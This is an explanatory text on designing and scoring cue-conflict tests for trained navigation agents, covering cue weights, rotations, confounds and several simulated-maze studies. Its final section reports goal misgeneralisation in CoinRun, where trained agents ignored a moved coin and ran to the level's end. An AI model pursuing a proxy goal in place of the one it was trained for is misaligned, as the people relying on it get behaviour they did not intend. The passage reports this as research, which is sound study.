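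Every condition of a cue test should use the same list of starting positions and headings, because a policy's behaviour can depend heavily on where it starts. In *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026), researchers trained a simulated baby to roll over and ran each trained model for 100 episodes. A single model used different patterns of support and movement depending on its initial conditions, although the researchers could not work out which conditions led to which pattern. If the starts differed between the moved and unmoved conditions, a difference like this could be mistaken for an effect of the cue. The starts should also be about equally far from the predicted places, as they were for the rats in the displaced pool, so that an agent doesn't choose one place because it is nearer.

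The unmoved control uses the same frozen policy and starts as the moved condition, but keeps every cue in its training position. If the moved condition has no goal, the control should have none either. The control measures how accurately the agent searches when the cues agree, and any error the agent makes there will also be present in the moved condition.

Running a thousand episodes measures one network's behavior precisely, but another network trained in the same way may have learned to rely on a different cue, so the number of networks to train has to be chosen separately from the number of episodes. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) measured how performance varied between training runs of policies for a low-cost robot arm. Four copies of a policy called SmolVLA, trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10 attempts. If all four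 had the same underlying success rate, their scores would typically have a standard deviation of about 1.6 successes, but the actual figure is about 2.9. For another type of policy, called ACT, scores differed between seeds no more than chance would explain. A single trained network's score also varied between tests, so the study had to test single networks repeatedly to separate this variation from differences between seeds.

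When a cue test is used to support a claim about a training method, the sample size is the number of trained networks. Ten networks with 100 episodes each support such a claim better than one network with 1,000. Testing different architectures broadens the claim further, and the study of agents on the linear track did this by checking its results across 162 models.

### Scoring a shift

The cue weight expresses how far the agent's search moved as a share of how far the cue moved. Let x_abs be the absolute location of the goal, d the arrow that describes the shift, and x the centre of the agent's search. Then

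w = (x − x_abs) · d / |d|².

The dot is the dot product, which picks out the part of one arrow that lies along another, and |d| is the length of the shift. The weight is 0 if the search stayed at the absolute location and 1 if it moved with the cue.

Suppose a pool moves 75 centimetres east and the agent's search is centred 60 centimetres east of the old goal. The weight is 60 × 75 / 75² = 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if the search were also 90 centimetres too far north, close to neither predicted place, because the calculation leaves out displacement at right angles to the shift. The sideways distance therefore has to be reported with the weight.

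Researchers who study eye movements use the same measure. *Integration of allocentric and egocentric visual information* (Abedi Khoozani, Bharmauria and colleagues, 2022) drew on an experiment in which monkeys saw a dot near two crossed lines and later had to look at where the dot had been. When the lines reappeared 8 degrees from their original position, the monkeys' gaze moved part of the way with them, with average weights of 0.30 to 0.35. The researchers then trained a neural network to reproduce the monkeys' eye movements by showing it the right answers rather than rewarding it. The network's weights on this measure averaged between 0.24 and 0.32.

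The weight and the network's overall accuracy measure different things. Abedi Khoozani and colleagues note that predictions can be equally far from the monkey's gaze and still imply different weights, since an error towards the shifted lines raises the weight and an equal error away from them lowers it. They confirmed this by blanking out the image that contained the shifted lines. The network still explained about 75% of the variation in gaze, much as before, but its average weights fell to between 0.04 and 0.14. The weights did not fall to exactly 0 even though the network had no information about the shift, so small positive weights need cautious interpretation.

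To remove constant errors, the researchers subtracted the average gaze error on trials without a shift, separately for each target position. The equivalent in a navigation test is to replace x_abs in the formula with the centre of search in the unmoved control. If agents in the control stop 6 centimetres short of the goal, they will probably do so in the moved arena too, so that error should not count as evidence about the cue.

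The experimenter also has to decide which part of the path counts as search. Averaging position over the whole path pulls the estimated search centre towards the start, because it includes the journey from there. An agent that finds no goal at its preferred place may also look elsewhere, and its average position eventually becomes a poor guide to where it went first. It is safer to score the first place where the agent stops or turns back, or the first predicted place it enters, and to report later search separately.

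A larger shift gives a more precise weight, but it also produces views that differ more from those in training. If the search positions in n independent episodes have a standard deviation of σ along the shift, the standard error of the weight is roughly σ / (|d| √n), ignoring the error in the control. With a standard deviation of 30 centimetres and 100 episodes, a shift of 75 centimetres gives a standard error of 0.04. A shift of 15 centimetres gives 0.2, which is too large to distinguish a weight of 0.3 from one of 0.6 with any confidence.

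A large shift can also put the predicted place out of reach. If a wall stands 60 centimetres along a 75-centimetre shift, an agent that follows the cue completely will stop at the wall and score 0.8. In a virtual reality study with people, *Integration of visual landmark cues in spatial memory*, Newman and McNamara (2021) left out trials in which the landmarks moved apart, partly because participants following them might have walked into the walls of the real room, and warning them would have made them stop early.

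### Scoring a rotation

In a rotation test, the cues' weight is the change in the agent's direction divided by the angle the cues turned. If the cues turn 90 degrees and the agent's direction changes by 72 degrees, the weight is 72 / 90 = 0.8.

The experimenter has to measure the agent's direction from the point around which the cues turned. In a pool with a radius of 75 centimetres and a goal 37.5 centimetres east of the centre, turning the cues a quarter turn anticlockwise moves the predicted place to 37.5 centimetres north of the centre. An agent that starts at the southern edge and follows the cues completely heads about 27 degrees east of north before the turn and due north after it. Its heading changes by only 27 degrees, so dividing by 90 gives a weight of 0.3 instead of 1. The experimenter can avoid this error by starting the agent at the centre, or by recording the direction from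 the centre to the place where it searched.

The usual way to average headings is to draw each one as an arrow of length 1, add the arrows and take the direction of the sum. This mean direction is the angle whose sine and cosine are proportional to the average sine and average cosine of the headings. An ordinary average doesn't work because it turns 350 and 10 degrees into 180, which is due south, when both headings are nearly due north. The length of the summed arrow, divided by the number of headings, measures how closely they agree. It is 1 if all the headings are the same and close to 0 if they are spread evenly in all directions, in which case the mean direction has no meaning.

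A half turn can show which of two cue groups an agent follows, but it can't measure an intermediate weight. The two predicted directions are exactly opposite, so the direction halfway between them could be on either side, and a clockwise half turn is the same as an anticlockwise one. Smaller angles avoid this. It also helps to turn the cues both ways. *Independent working memory resources for egocentric and allocentric spatial information* displaced a landmark by 6 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise. Suppose an agent gives the turned cues a true weight of 0.5 and always veers 10 degrees clockwise. If the cues turn 30 degrees clockwise, its direction changes by 25 degrees clockwise, for an apparent weight of 0.83. If they turn 30 degrees anticlockwise, its direction changes by only 5 degrees anticlockwise, for an apparent weight of 0.17. The average of the two is 0.5, the true weight.

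A weight measured at one angle may not hold at another. *A theoretical account of cue averaging in the rodent head direction system* describes a model of the brain cells that signal which way a rat is facing. In the model, the signalled direction turns most of the way towards a visual landmark when the conflict is small, but the landmark's influence breaks down when the conflict is large. This happens at smaller conflicts if the landmark is less salient. Human results vary even more. In one of the experiments that Kessler and colleagues analysed, people chose a direction between those indicated by the landmarks and by their own sense of movement after a turn of 15 degrees. In another, by Zhao and Warren, people often ignored their own sense of movement even when the landmarks had turned by 90 degrees. Testing several angles and plotting the change in direction against them shows whether the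 weight is constant, in which case the plot is a straight line.

Kessler and colleagues also argue that the final weight of each cue depends on what the walker encountered along the route, as well as on how reliable the cue is. In their model, a walker keeps updating an uncertain estimate of its own position, and seeing the landmarks on the way back corrects its heading. This is a reason to report an artificial agent's cue weights for the first heading separately from those for the final search.

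### What a weight of one half can mean

An average weight of 0.5 seems to show that an agent gives two cues equal importance, but several kinds of behaviour produce it.

| What happens in the test | Weight in single episodes | Average for each network | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every network searches halfway between the two places | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every network goes to one place or the other, varying by episode | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
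| Half the networks follow one cue and half follow the other | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| The networks wander aimlessly around a pool moved by its radius | Anything | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

The last row follows from the geometry of the displaced pool. If a subject swam evenly over the whole area, its centre of search would be exactly halfway between the absolute and relative locations. Hamilton and colleagues scored each location separately to guard against this.

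Plotting the weight of every episode, grouped by network, separates the four cases. Blending gives one cluster in the middle, and switching gives two clusters within each network. If the networks differ from one another, each has a single cluster at one end. The rats tested after 24 trials in the nearly full pool similarly split into two groups of four.

Blending and switching can be harder to tell apart when an agent does some of each. Harootonian, Ekstrom and Wilson (2022), in *Combination and competition between path integration and landmark navigation*, tested people wearing virtual-reality headsets. Participants turned away from a door and then had to turn back to it in the dark. On most trials they saw the room for 300 milliseconds on the way, sometimes from a misleading angle. If m is a person's own estimate of their heading and f is the heading that the flash implies, a person who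 combines the two arrives at

m + K(f − m),

where K lies between 0 and 1 and plays the same part as the cue weight. But a sensible person will also doubt the flash if it is far from m. Let P be the probability that the person gives to the flash being genuine. One model multiplies the correction by P on every trial. In a competing model, which the researchers call hybrid, the person makes the full correction with probability P and otherwise ignores the flash.

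The two models can give the flash the same average weight, in which case only the spread of single trials distinguishes them. If K is 0.8, P is 0.5 and the flash is off by 90 degrees, the average weight is 0.4 in both, but the first model corrects by 36 degrees every time, while the hybrid model corrects by 72 degrees on half the trials and not at all on the rest. Harootonian and colleagues fitted these and two simpler models to each participant's trials, with a penalty for extra parameters, and the hybrid model fitted best for nearly all of the 30 participants. Some participants mostly ignored the flash and others relied on it almost completely, but the hybrid model accounted for both with different settings. The same procedure would work for a trained network, which can supply far more trials than a person can.

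A nonsignificant difference from 0.5 can be weak evidence that two cues are weighted equally. *Older Adults Show Reduced Spatial Precision but Preserved Strategy-Use During Spatial Navigation* describes a test in which researchers moved one of four distant mountains and compared its influence with that of the other three. Among younger participants, the weight did not differ significantly from 0.5, but the data were only about one and a half times as likely if the true value was 0.5 as if it was not. The scale also ran in the opposite direction from the one used here, with values below 0.5 meaning that the moved mountain had more influence. A weight is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers state which cue each end of the scale stands for.

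### How a test can mislead

Moving a cue can produce views the agent never saw in training, and a network may respond badly to them for reasons unrelated to navigation. A useful control is a sham change, such as a new picture on the wall, that makes the view equally unfamiliar but leaves every predicted place where it was. If the agent fails this control too, its failure in the real test is weak evidence about which cue it was using. Shifting the cue by several distances, from small to large, also shows whether the agent's search moves gradually or its behaviour breaks down at some point.

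Cue conflicts have an advantage over tests that remove a cue, because all the familiar cues are still present and the result can't easily be attributed to a missing one. *Learned predictiveness training modulates biases towards using boundary or landmark cues* makes this argument about people who searched for a hidden goal in a trapezium-shaped arena with landmarks. Earlier training had made either the landmarks or the arena's shape relevant, and in a conflict test people tended to search in the location indicated by the kind of cue they had learned was relevant. Removing cues can also exaggerate the importance of those that remain. Newman and McNamara cite earlier evidence that landmarks interfere with each other, so that each contributes more when shown alone than with others.

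Landmarks that look alike can produce a misleading score. Suppose four identical posters hang at equal distances around a circular arena, and the experimenter turns them clockwise by 60 degrees. Each old position now has a poster 60 degrees clockwise of it and another 30 degrees anticlockwise. An agent with some other sense of direction may mistake the nearer poster for the one it knows, turn 30 degrees anticlockwise and score a weight of −0.5, even though it is following the posters closely. The experimenter can make the landmarks distinguishable, or work out the predicted place for every possible mix-up before the test.

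Symmetrical arenas also give more than one predicted place. In a rectangular box, an agent that goes by shape, like Cheng's disoriented rats, would find two corners that match. The average of those corners is the middle of the box, where the agent never searched. The experimenter should count either corner as correct for the shape hypothesis and score the distance to the nearer one.

An experimenter who means to move one cue sometimes moves two. Turning a wall also turns the poster that hangs on it, and moving a lamp moves the shadows. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters other relevant features, and they give the example of teleporting an agent to a new position. The control is to run four conditions: neither cue moves, only the first moves, only the second moves, and both move. If the agent takes a simple weighted average of the cues, the weight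 for moving both should equal the sum of the weights for moving each one alone.

That sum often fails for cues that belong together. In *Integration of egocentric and allocentric information during memory-guided reaching*, people reached for a remembered object in a picture after the researchers had shifted some of the other objects. Moving a single object hardly affected where people reached. When three or five nearby objects moved together, reaches shifted in the same direction, with weights as high as 43%. An experimenter who had moved the objects one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered. The first step of the procedure therefore sorts cues into groups, and it is better to start with a large group and break it up afterwards.

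A frozen network is less likely than a rat to learn during the test, but a recurrent network can still adapt through its memory. If the memory carries over between episodes, the agent may store the cue's new position, particularly if it can still reach the goal and receives the reward as an input. The experimenter should therefore reset the memory before each episode and leave the goal out. The researchers who used the 15-square grid went further and randomised the network's initial internal state on every trial, so that it could not rely on a fixed starting state. Beyret and colleagues note that animal researchers are usually interested in behaviour on the first presentation of a new maze. Similarly, the first place an agent visits in an episode is better evidence than its later search, because the agent may adapt as it searches.

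### When the agent reaches none of the predicted places

Sometimes the agent goes neither to the place fixed by the cue that moved nor to the place fixed by the others. The policy may have broken down in the unfamiliar view, or the agent may be following a cue that the experimenter did not list. It may also have learned the cues as a single pattern, so that none of them works without the others. A wall or another obstacle might have stopped it before it reached a predicted place.

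The agent's path can help show which of these happened. Liu and Borisyuk trained a model to sort their agents' paths into five types: stuck, circling, testing corners, navigating indirectly and navigating directly. They count the last three as spatial strategies. An agent that used to navigate directly and now gets stuck has probably lost the ability to act on what it observes. If it instead travels nearly straight to an unexpected place from many different starts, it is more likely to be following something the experimenter overlooked.

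The experimenter can look for the overlooked cue by plotting the end points of the paths several times, each time relative to a different feature of the arena. If the end points are scattered on a map of the room but tightly clustered on a map centred on a lamp, the agent was probably steering by the lamp. This can only suggest an explanation, because with enough features, one will fit by chance. To test it, the experimenter has to move the lamp, predict where the agent will go and run the frozen policy again.

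## What have such tests shown in agents trained to find a hidden goal?

Where one very small simulated agent turns on its way to a hidden goal depends on the corners of its arena. In a small-scale relocation test, Govoni and Romanczuk (2025, *Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps*) moved one corner of the arena after training, left the network unchanged, and mapped the agent's paths again. The lines along which it turned changed shape and position.

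### Eight rays and no memory

The arena is a square with four different walls, 1,000 units on a side, and the goal is a circular patch with a radius of 50 units that the agent can't see. The agent sees 144 degrees of its surroundings along eight rays, each of which detects which wall it hits but not how far away the wall is. A small convolutional network, which applies the same filters to neighbouring rays, and one further layer turn these readings into the angle of the next turn, from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right. The angle also sets the agent's speed, which falls from 2 units per step when it goes straight to zero when it turns the full 90 degrees. The network has fewer than 300 parameters.

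The network has no recurrent layer, so the agent does the same thing every time it has the same view, whatever route it took. It can't add up its own movements or remember a corner after turning away from it. If it goes somewhere new after a corner moves, it must be responding to what it currently sees of the walls.

Govoni and Romanczuk trained the agent by evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning. In each of 1,000 generations, the search tried 50 slightly different sets of weights, scored each by the time the agent took to reach the patch plus any distance remaining, and shifted the weights towards those that scored well. The walls never move during training, so here too the score cannot show which corners a policy uses.

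In the tests, the agent could walk straight through the patch and each episode still ran for 500 steps, so every test episode was a probe trial. Govoni and Romanczuk started the agent from points 25 units apart all over the arena, facing in 16 directions at each. The paths showed that a network with no memory, no distance information and no sense of its own movement can find a hidden place in an open arena. Researchers often think this task requires a cognitive map, but the result doesn't show that rats do it the way the network does.

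### Why the agent turns where it does

Many of the trained agents travelled in straight segments joined by single sharp turns. When Govoni and Romanczuk plotted the paths together, the turns fell on curves that ran across the arena from one corner to the next.

The curves on which the agent turned come from its rays. Each ray identifies only a wall, so the agent's input changes only when a ray crosses a corner from one wall to another. At some places, two rays cross two neighbouring corners at the same moment. Govoni and Romanczuk searched numerically for all such places, and the result reproduced the curves.

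The points from which two corners appear a fixed angle apart lie on an arc that passes through both corners. School geometry makes it an arc of a circle, while Govoni and Romanczuk describe their curves as elliptical. If the angle is γ, the arc's distance from the middle of a wall 1,000 units long is

h = 500 / tan(γ/2).

If the eight rays are evenly spaced, with one at each edge of the view, any two are separated by a multiple of about 20.6 degrees, up to 144 degrees. A wall always fills at least 45 degrees of the view from inside the square, so only the five widest separations can span one. The matching arcs lie about 162, 269, 399, 572 and 837 units out from the wall. Each of the four walls has its own set, so the agent has only 20 arcs from which to build a route. With 16 rays there would be 11 arcs per wall.

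The trained agents didn't always turn exactly on these arcs. With a field of view of 144 degrees, some arcs run through the patch, but with a slightly narrower or wider view, those arcs miss it. Agents trained with the narrower or wider views still reached the patch. They began turning faster just before reaching an arc, which brought the corner into view sooner and moved the turning point to a more useful place.

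Govoni and Romanczuk also changed the field of view and the speed of a trained agent, and both changes shifted the turning lines. In a cue test on a robot, a camera with a different lens or a motor that runs slightly faster than in training could therefore move the place where the robot searches, even if no landmark moved.

### Measuring the influence of one corner

Govoni and Romanczuk map the agent's paths after moving the north-west corner but do not give a cue weight, though the geometry gives an expected value. Suppose an agent turns on an arc set by the two ends of the west wall, and the experimenter moves the north-west corner 100 units north, making the wall 1,100 units long. The south-west corner stays in place, so the arc grows by a tenth in every direction from it. The arc's midpoint lies opposite the middle of the wall, so it moves 50 units north. By the formula in the previous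 section, the north-west corner's weight is 0.5.

This agent uses only the two corners. The result looks like a compromise between the corner and some other kind of cue because the two corners fix the line together and the experimenter moved only one of them. Moving both corners 100 units north would move the arc by the full 100 units and give a weight of 1.

The corner test covers a single trained agent, and agents from different training runs used different sets of lines and combined them into different routes. Moving the north-west corner might not affect an agent whose route depends on the southern and eastern arcs. A reliable estimate would require moving each corner in turn for many separately trained agents.

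The February 2025 version of the study does not describe rotating the walls or shifting the whole arena. Neither test would be informative for an agent that has no compass and cannot see beyond the walls.

### Three strategies

Agents with the same bodies, inputs and surroundings learned two clearly different ways of reaching the patch, and agents that also received distances learned another. Govoni and Romanczuk sorted them using two measurements of the path.

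Decorrelation time measures how long an agent keeps to its initial heading. The researchers skip the first 25 steps, while the agent is getting its bearings, and then average the cosine of the angle between its current heading and its heading at step 25. The average starts at 1, and the decorrelation time is the number of steps until it drops below one half. If every agent turned at the same rate, that would happen when they had turned 60 degrees.

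Directedness measures how predictable the heading is at a given place. The researchers divide the arena into small areas, sort the headings in each area into 16 directions and calculate the entropy H, which is largest when all 16 directions are equally common. Directedness is then

D = 1 − H / log 16.

This measure equals 1 if agents always pass through an area in the same direction and 0 if all directions are equally likely. If four directions are equally likely and the others never occur, it is 0.5.

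| Strategy | Input | Typical path | Decorrelation time | Directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect sequential | Which wall each ray hits | Straight segments joined by sharp turns | 105 to 140 steps | Above 0.65 |
| Biased diffusive | Which wall each ray hits | Loops and spins that drift towards the goal | Below 90 steps | Below 0.6 |
| Direct pathing | Wall identity and distance | Nearly straight to the goal | Above 155 steps | Above 0.65 |

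The boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. Govoni and Romanczuk drew them conservatively, classified the runs that fell in between by looking at their paths, and relabelled a few others as hybrids. Standard clustering programs grouped the runs similarly without being given the boundaries.

Govoni and Romanczuk averaged each agent's action over 64 headings at each point in the arena, and the results show that the agents that loop rely on the same geometry as the agents that go straight. The looping agents' average actions point towards the patch from all around, and the curves between the corners are still visible in the pattern. These agents keep turning, so they sample many headings and drift in the average direction. An agent that travels in straight segments takes only a few of the possible headings at any point, so the average over all of them hardly affects its path, and the point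 where its average actions balance need not coincide with the patch.

We therefore cannot safely infer which cue an agent relies on from the shape of its path. In *A taxonomy of spatial navigation in mammals*, Vijayabaskaran, Zeng and colleagues start from Parra-Barrero and colleagues' two-level scheme, which places navigation strategies above behaviours. Two agents in this arena can behave very differently while using the same corners to orient themselves.

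### Noise, resolution and distance

Govoni and Romanczuk also added noise to the agents' visual angle without moving anything. The noise made the indirect sequential agents unreliable but did little harm to the biased diffusive ones. This fits how they move, since an agent that makes two or three decisive turns can miss one because of a single misleading view, while an agent that turns constantly gets another look within a few steps.

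Agents with fewer rays tended to develop a strategy of moving in straight segments (indirect sequential), while those with more rays tended to develop a looping one (biased diffusive). Indirect sequential agents performed best with 8 rays and biased diffusive agents with 16. At their best the two did about equally well, but the looping agents needed twice as much visual processing per step. A cue test on 8-ray agents would therefore tend to sample the straight-segment strategy, and the same test on 16-ray agents the looping one, even though the arena and its landmarks are identical.

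In another set of runs, the agents also received the distance to each wall on a logarithmic scale, and Govoni and Romanczuk varied the strength of this signal. At full strength, agents learned to head almost straight for the patch, and their times approached the theoretical minimum. As the signal became weaker, direct paths grew less common and then disappeared abruptly, leaving only the two angle-based strategies. Direct agents still performed considerably better than the others at those weaker settings, so there was still an incentive to use distance. The researchers conclude that the networks could no longer use the signal effectively. A trained policy may therefore not use a helpful cue that its sensors supply.

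Changing the size of the arena would test whether a policy uses distance. If every wall doubled in length, an agent that senses only which wall lies at which angle would have the same view at each point as at the corresponding point in the original arena. The lines where it turns and the place where it searches would therefore move outwards in proportion. An agent with distance input would detect the change and might search at the trained distance from one or more walls. The bees that searched further from a larger cylinder behaved like the agent without distance input. The scaling would be only approximate because the agent's steps would not grow with the arena, so an agent that loops would make smaller loops relative to the room.

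### The comparison with animals

Govoni and Romanczuk compare all three strategies with paths that other researchers recorded from rodents in the water pool. Many of those rodents swam directly to the platform. Others set off in a clearly wrong direction and then turned sharply towards the platform, which behavioural researchers usually call indirect search. Some spun as they approached, which counts as "self-orienting" in one classification and as directed search in others. Govoni and Romanczuk suggest that the detours may be part of a working strategy rather than errors or searching.

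They find similar patterns in animals and cells. Fruit flies, locusts and zebrafish facing two attractive targets move towards the midpoint until the angle between the targets reaches a critical size, then choose one. These critical points lie on curves like those where the agents turn. Sperm cells swim in loops as they follow a chemical gradient to the egg, much as the biased diffusive agents loop towards the patch.

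These comparisons concern the shapes of paths, and similar paths can have different causes. The insects and fish were choosing between two goals, while the corners that guide the agents are not goals. Rodents have memory and a sense of their own movement. The arenas also differ in size. If the agent moved at a rat's swimming speed of 15 centimetres per second, its arena would be 75 metres across, while a laboratory pool is one or two metres across. A better comparison would apply the same manipulation to agents and animals. If some rats do turn where two landmarks are a certain angle apart, moving one of those landmarks should move the turn by an amount that can be predicted from the geometry.

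### Seven simulated pools

Liu and Borisyuk trained their agents with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They built seven versions of their simulated water maze, with the platform in the same place and different features on the walls. Four versions had no poster, and their walls were one colour, two colours arranged symmetrically, two colours arranged asymmetrically, or four colours. In the other three, all the walls were the same colour and a small poster hung on the north, east or west wall. The researchers trained 10 new agents in each version, for 3 million time steps each.

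To see how behaviour developed, the researchers saved copies of each network at eight points in training, from the start to about 2.5 million steps. They ran each copy from the same 100 starting positions and headings. An image-recognition network then sorted pictures of the paths into the five types described earlier: stuck, circling, corner testing, indirect and direct.

| Features on the walls | Corners where the platform could be, judging by the view | Paths late in training |
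|---|---|---|
| Four colours | 1 | Almost all direct |
| Two colours, asymmetrical | 1 | Almost all direct |
| Two colours, symmetrical | 2 | Half direct, half corner testing |
| One colour | 4 | A quarter direct, a quarter corner testing, half circling |
| Poster on the east wall | 1 | Almost all direct |
| Poster on the north wall | 1 | Mainly direct and corner testing |
| Poster on the west wall | 1 | Mainly direct and corner testing |

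The middle column shows the reason for the splits. In the one-colour arena, the agent has to guess among four corners that look alike. With two colours arranged symmetrically, only two corners match, so the agent's first choice is correct half the time. Cheng's disoriented rats faced the same choice between two matching corners in the rectangular box.

These figures also show a weakness in the labels. An agent in the one-colour arena might always go to the nearest corner and, if the platform isn't there, continue round. The classifier calls the path direct if the first corner is correct, corner testing if the second is, and circling if the agent must continue. Only the first two count as spatial strategies, so luck can determine whether the same policy is labelled spatial. The paper acknowledges that a lucky first guess in corner testing will probably be classified as direct navigation. Overall,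 the classifier was about 80% accurate on examples that people had labelled, and over 90% accurate at separating spatial from non-spatial paths.

Late in training, some agents in the symmetrical two-colour arena also became stuck and could no longer navigate reliably, which lowered the average performance in that arena. If the researchers had examined only the final networks, they would have missed the period when those agents could solve the task.

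### Why the position of the poster mattered

Agents learned the task much more easily with the poster on the east wall than on the north or west wall. The platform is near the south-east corner, so an agent heading for it can often keep an eastern poster in view. With the poster on the north or west wall, the agent has to look for the poster, work out its own position and then swim away from the only feature that distinguishes the walls.

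Looking around is slow in this simulation because the agent can't turn and move at the same time. Turning to face the other way takes about 16 steps, in which it could have travelled more than half the width of the arena. The field of view covers only about a sixth of a full circle, so the poster is usually out of sight at the start. Many agents swam to the corner they happened to be facing and corrected their course if the platform wasn't there. This worked in the episodes where they faced the right way, and the reward reinforced the habit.

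Agents trained with a northern or western poster reached similar performance, which the geometry helps to explain. If the platform is equally far from the south and east walls, the two arenas are mirror images. The platform is far behind and to the right of an agent facing the northern poster, and equally far behind but to the left of an agent facing the western one. An agent without a compass would face the same problem in both, with left and right swapped.

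In both of these arenas, agents often circled early in training, then mostly switched to direct paths and corner testing. Liu and Borisyuk compare this to rodents, which at first search randomly or without using landmarks and develop spatial strategies with experience. The order is similar, but the agents' circling already depends on a cue. Circling reaches the platform only if the agent keeps the right distance from the wall, so the agent must have learned how far the platform is from the edge, even though it hasn't yet learned to use the poster.

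### Training with other cues is not the same as moving them

Liu and Borisyuk trained separate agents for each arrangement of cues. This shows which cues are sufficient to learn the task and how quickly agents learn it with them. Blodgett and colleagues did something similar with rats when they arranged the maze so that only one rule led to food. Govoni and Romanczuk instead moved a corner after an agent had finished training. Moving a cue in this way shows whether that particular policy relies on it.

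The agents trained with a poster on the east wall learned to swim directly to the platform, so the poster and the plain walls together provide enough information to find it. But direct paths don't show whether an agent measures its distance from the poster or from the walls. Sliding the poster and testing the agent with its network weights frozen would show this, as in the poster arena at the beginning.

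An agent trained with the northern poster may also look at it once and then navigate from memory. If an experimenter slid the poster after the agent had turned away, such an agent would swim to the old location, while one that checked again would correct its course.

In the two studies, the researchers moved only one landmark, the north-west corner, after an agent had been trained, and that agent came from evolutionary search. The comparison of seven pools involves 70 agents trained by reinforcement learning, but it measures what they learned in different surroundings.

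Researchers can also remove a cue or make it uninformative. According to Govoni and Romanczuk, such a test showed that distant landmarks didn't affect the performance of an agent that Andrea Banino and colleagues described in 2018. That agent had developed internal signals resembling those of the brain's grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places. Govoni and Romanczuk's own agents depend entirely on the corners, which would count as very distant landmarks at the scale of a real rodent. The agents had different inputs and networks, so the results don't conflict. Banino's agent might also have used distant landmarks when they were present and coped without them when they weren't, so the removal test doesn't show that it would ignore landmarks that contradicted its other cues.

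### Settings that change the strategy but not the surroundings

Liu and Borisyuk studied the arena with the northern poster most closely, and found that the way an agent trains affects its strategy even when every cue stays the same. Batch size, the number of time steps of experience used for each network update, affected how well agents learned. Agents trained with batches of 800 or 1,600 steps generally didn't converge on the best policies. Those trained with 3,200 steps or more performed much better, and about as well as one another. Some agents found the platform early by circling and kept circling, although a faster method was available.

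The researchers also gave some agents an auxiliary task to learn alongside navigation. In some tasks, the network had to estimate a number, such as the distance to the platform or the angle between the agent's heading and east. In others, it had to choose a category, such as which quadrant the agent was in, which wall it was facing, or whether turning left or right would bring it to face north sooner. The simulator supplied the correct answers during training, and the network adjusted its weights to reduce its errors. Two further tasks instead gave small extra rewards, one for being near the platform and the other for visiting new parts of the pool.

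The category tasks generally led to better final policies but slowed early learning. Most of the number tasks made no significant difference, but estimating the angle to east helped more consistently throughout training than any other task. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that east may be the easiest direction to learn because the agent often faces that way on its route to the platform. Only the reward for exploring appeared to speed up early learning, presumably because an agent that covers more of the pool is more likely to run into the platform.

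Several of these tasks train the network to estimate the agent's heading. The simulator corrects the estimates using the true heading, but the agent's observations never include it, only the colours and distances along its lines of sight. The network therefore has to combine its view of the poster with a memory of the agent's turns. Two agents trained in the same arena could weight the poster and their own movements differently because only one of them was trained to estimate direction. Sliding the poster and comparing how agents trained with and without these tasks respond would measure the difference.

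### What the units in the network respond to

Liu and Borisyuk also looked for counterparts to place cells and to head-direction cells, which are brain cells that fire when an animal faces a particular way. They recorded the activity of each unit in one layer of the policy network during 216 episodes, 100 starting at random positions and 116 at the edge of the pool, facing the centre. They then mapped how each unit's activity varied with the agent's position and heading. Agents with more direction-sensitive units used direct paths more often and reached the platform sooner. Agents with more location-sensitive units did too, but to a lesser extent. Auxiliary tasks that required knowledge of location or direction encouraged units sensitive to that information.

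The way the researchers calculated the maps makes the result harder to interpret. To find a unit's value at a point, they multiplied its activity at each time step by a weight that shrinks with the agent's distance from the point, added up the products and, according to the formula in the paper, divided by the total number of time steps. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights. Because agents spend more time in some places than in others, the printed formula would make a unit whose activity never changed appear most active in the places the agents visited most, and it might look like a place cell. Subtracting the average over the whole map, which the researchers also did, would not remove this effect.

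The same formula applies to the maps of heading. An agent that takes direct paths to the south-east corner probably spends much of its time facing south and east, so a unit with constant activity could look sensitive to direction. If the code follows the formula, part of the link between direction-sensitive units and direct paths could come from the paths themselves. However, Liu and Borisyuk call the quantity a weighted average, so their code may have divided by the weights.

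A correct map of a unit's activity would still not show which cue drives it. A unit that is most active in the south-east corner could be responding to the distance from two walls, the remembered direction of the poster, or a view that occurs only there. O'Keefe and Conway had the same problem with place cells, so they rotated the landmarks to see whether the place fields moved. In the simulated pool, an experimenter could move the northern poster 60 units west and map the same units again. The peak of a unit that depended only on the poster would also move 60 units west, while the peak of a unit that depended on the distance to the walls would stay in place.

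## What happens when only the goal or a single object is moved?

Govoni and Romanczuk's agents could not see the patch they were looking for, so any test of what guided them had to change the walls. When the goal is visible, such as a coin or a piece of cheese, the experimenter can move it and leave the surroundings alone. If the goal always stood in one place during training, the agent may have learned to go to the object or to go to that place, since either would have earned it the same reward. Once the goal is moved, the agent will follow it if it learned to go to the object (a cue weight of 1) and return to the old spot if it learned the place (a weight of 0).

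### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The agents were trained with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. They observed the game's image and had no memory. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

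The researchers then put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding hazards on the way. The same thing happened in training runs with different random seeds. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

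The share of moved coins that an agent collects is a misleading score, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. In a replication titled *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The replication suggests that the small difference comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

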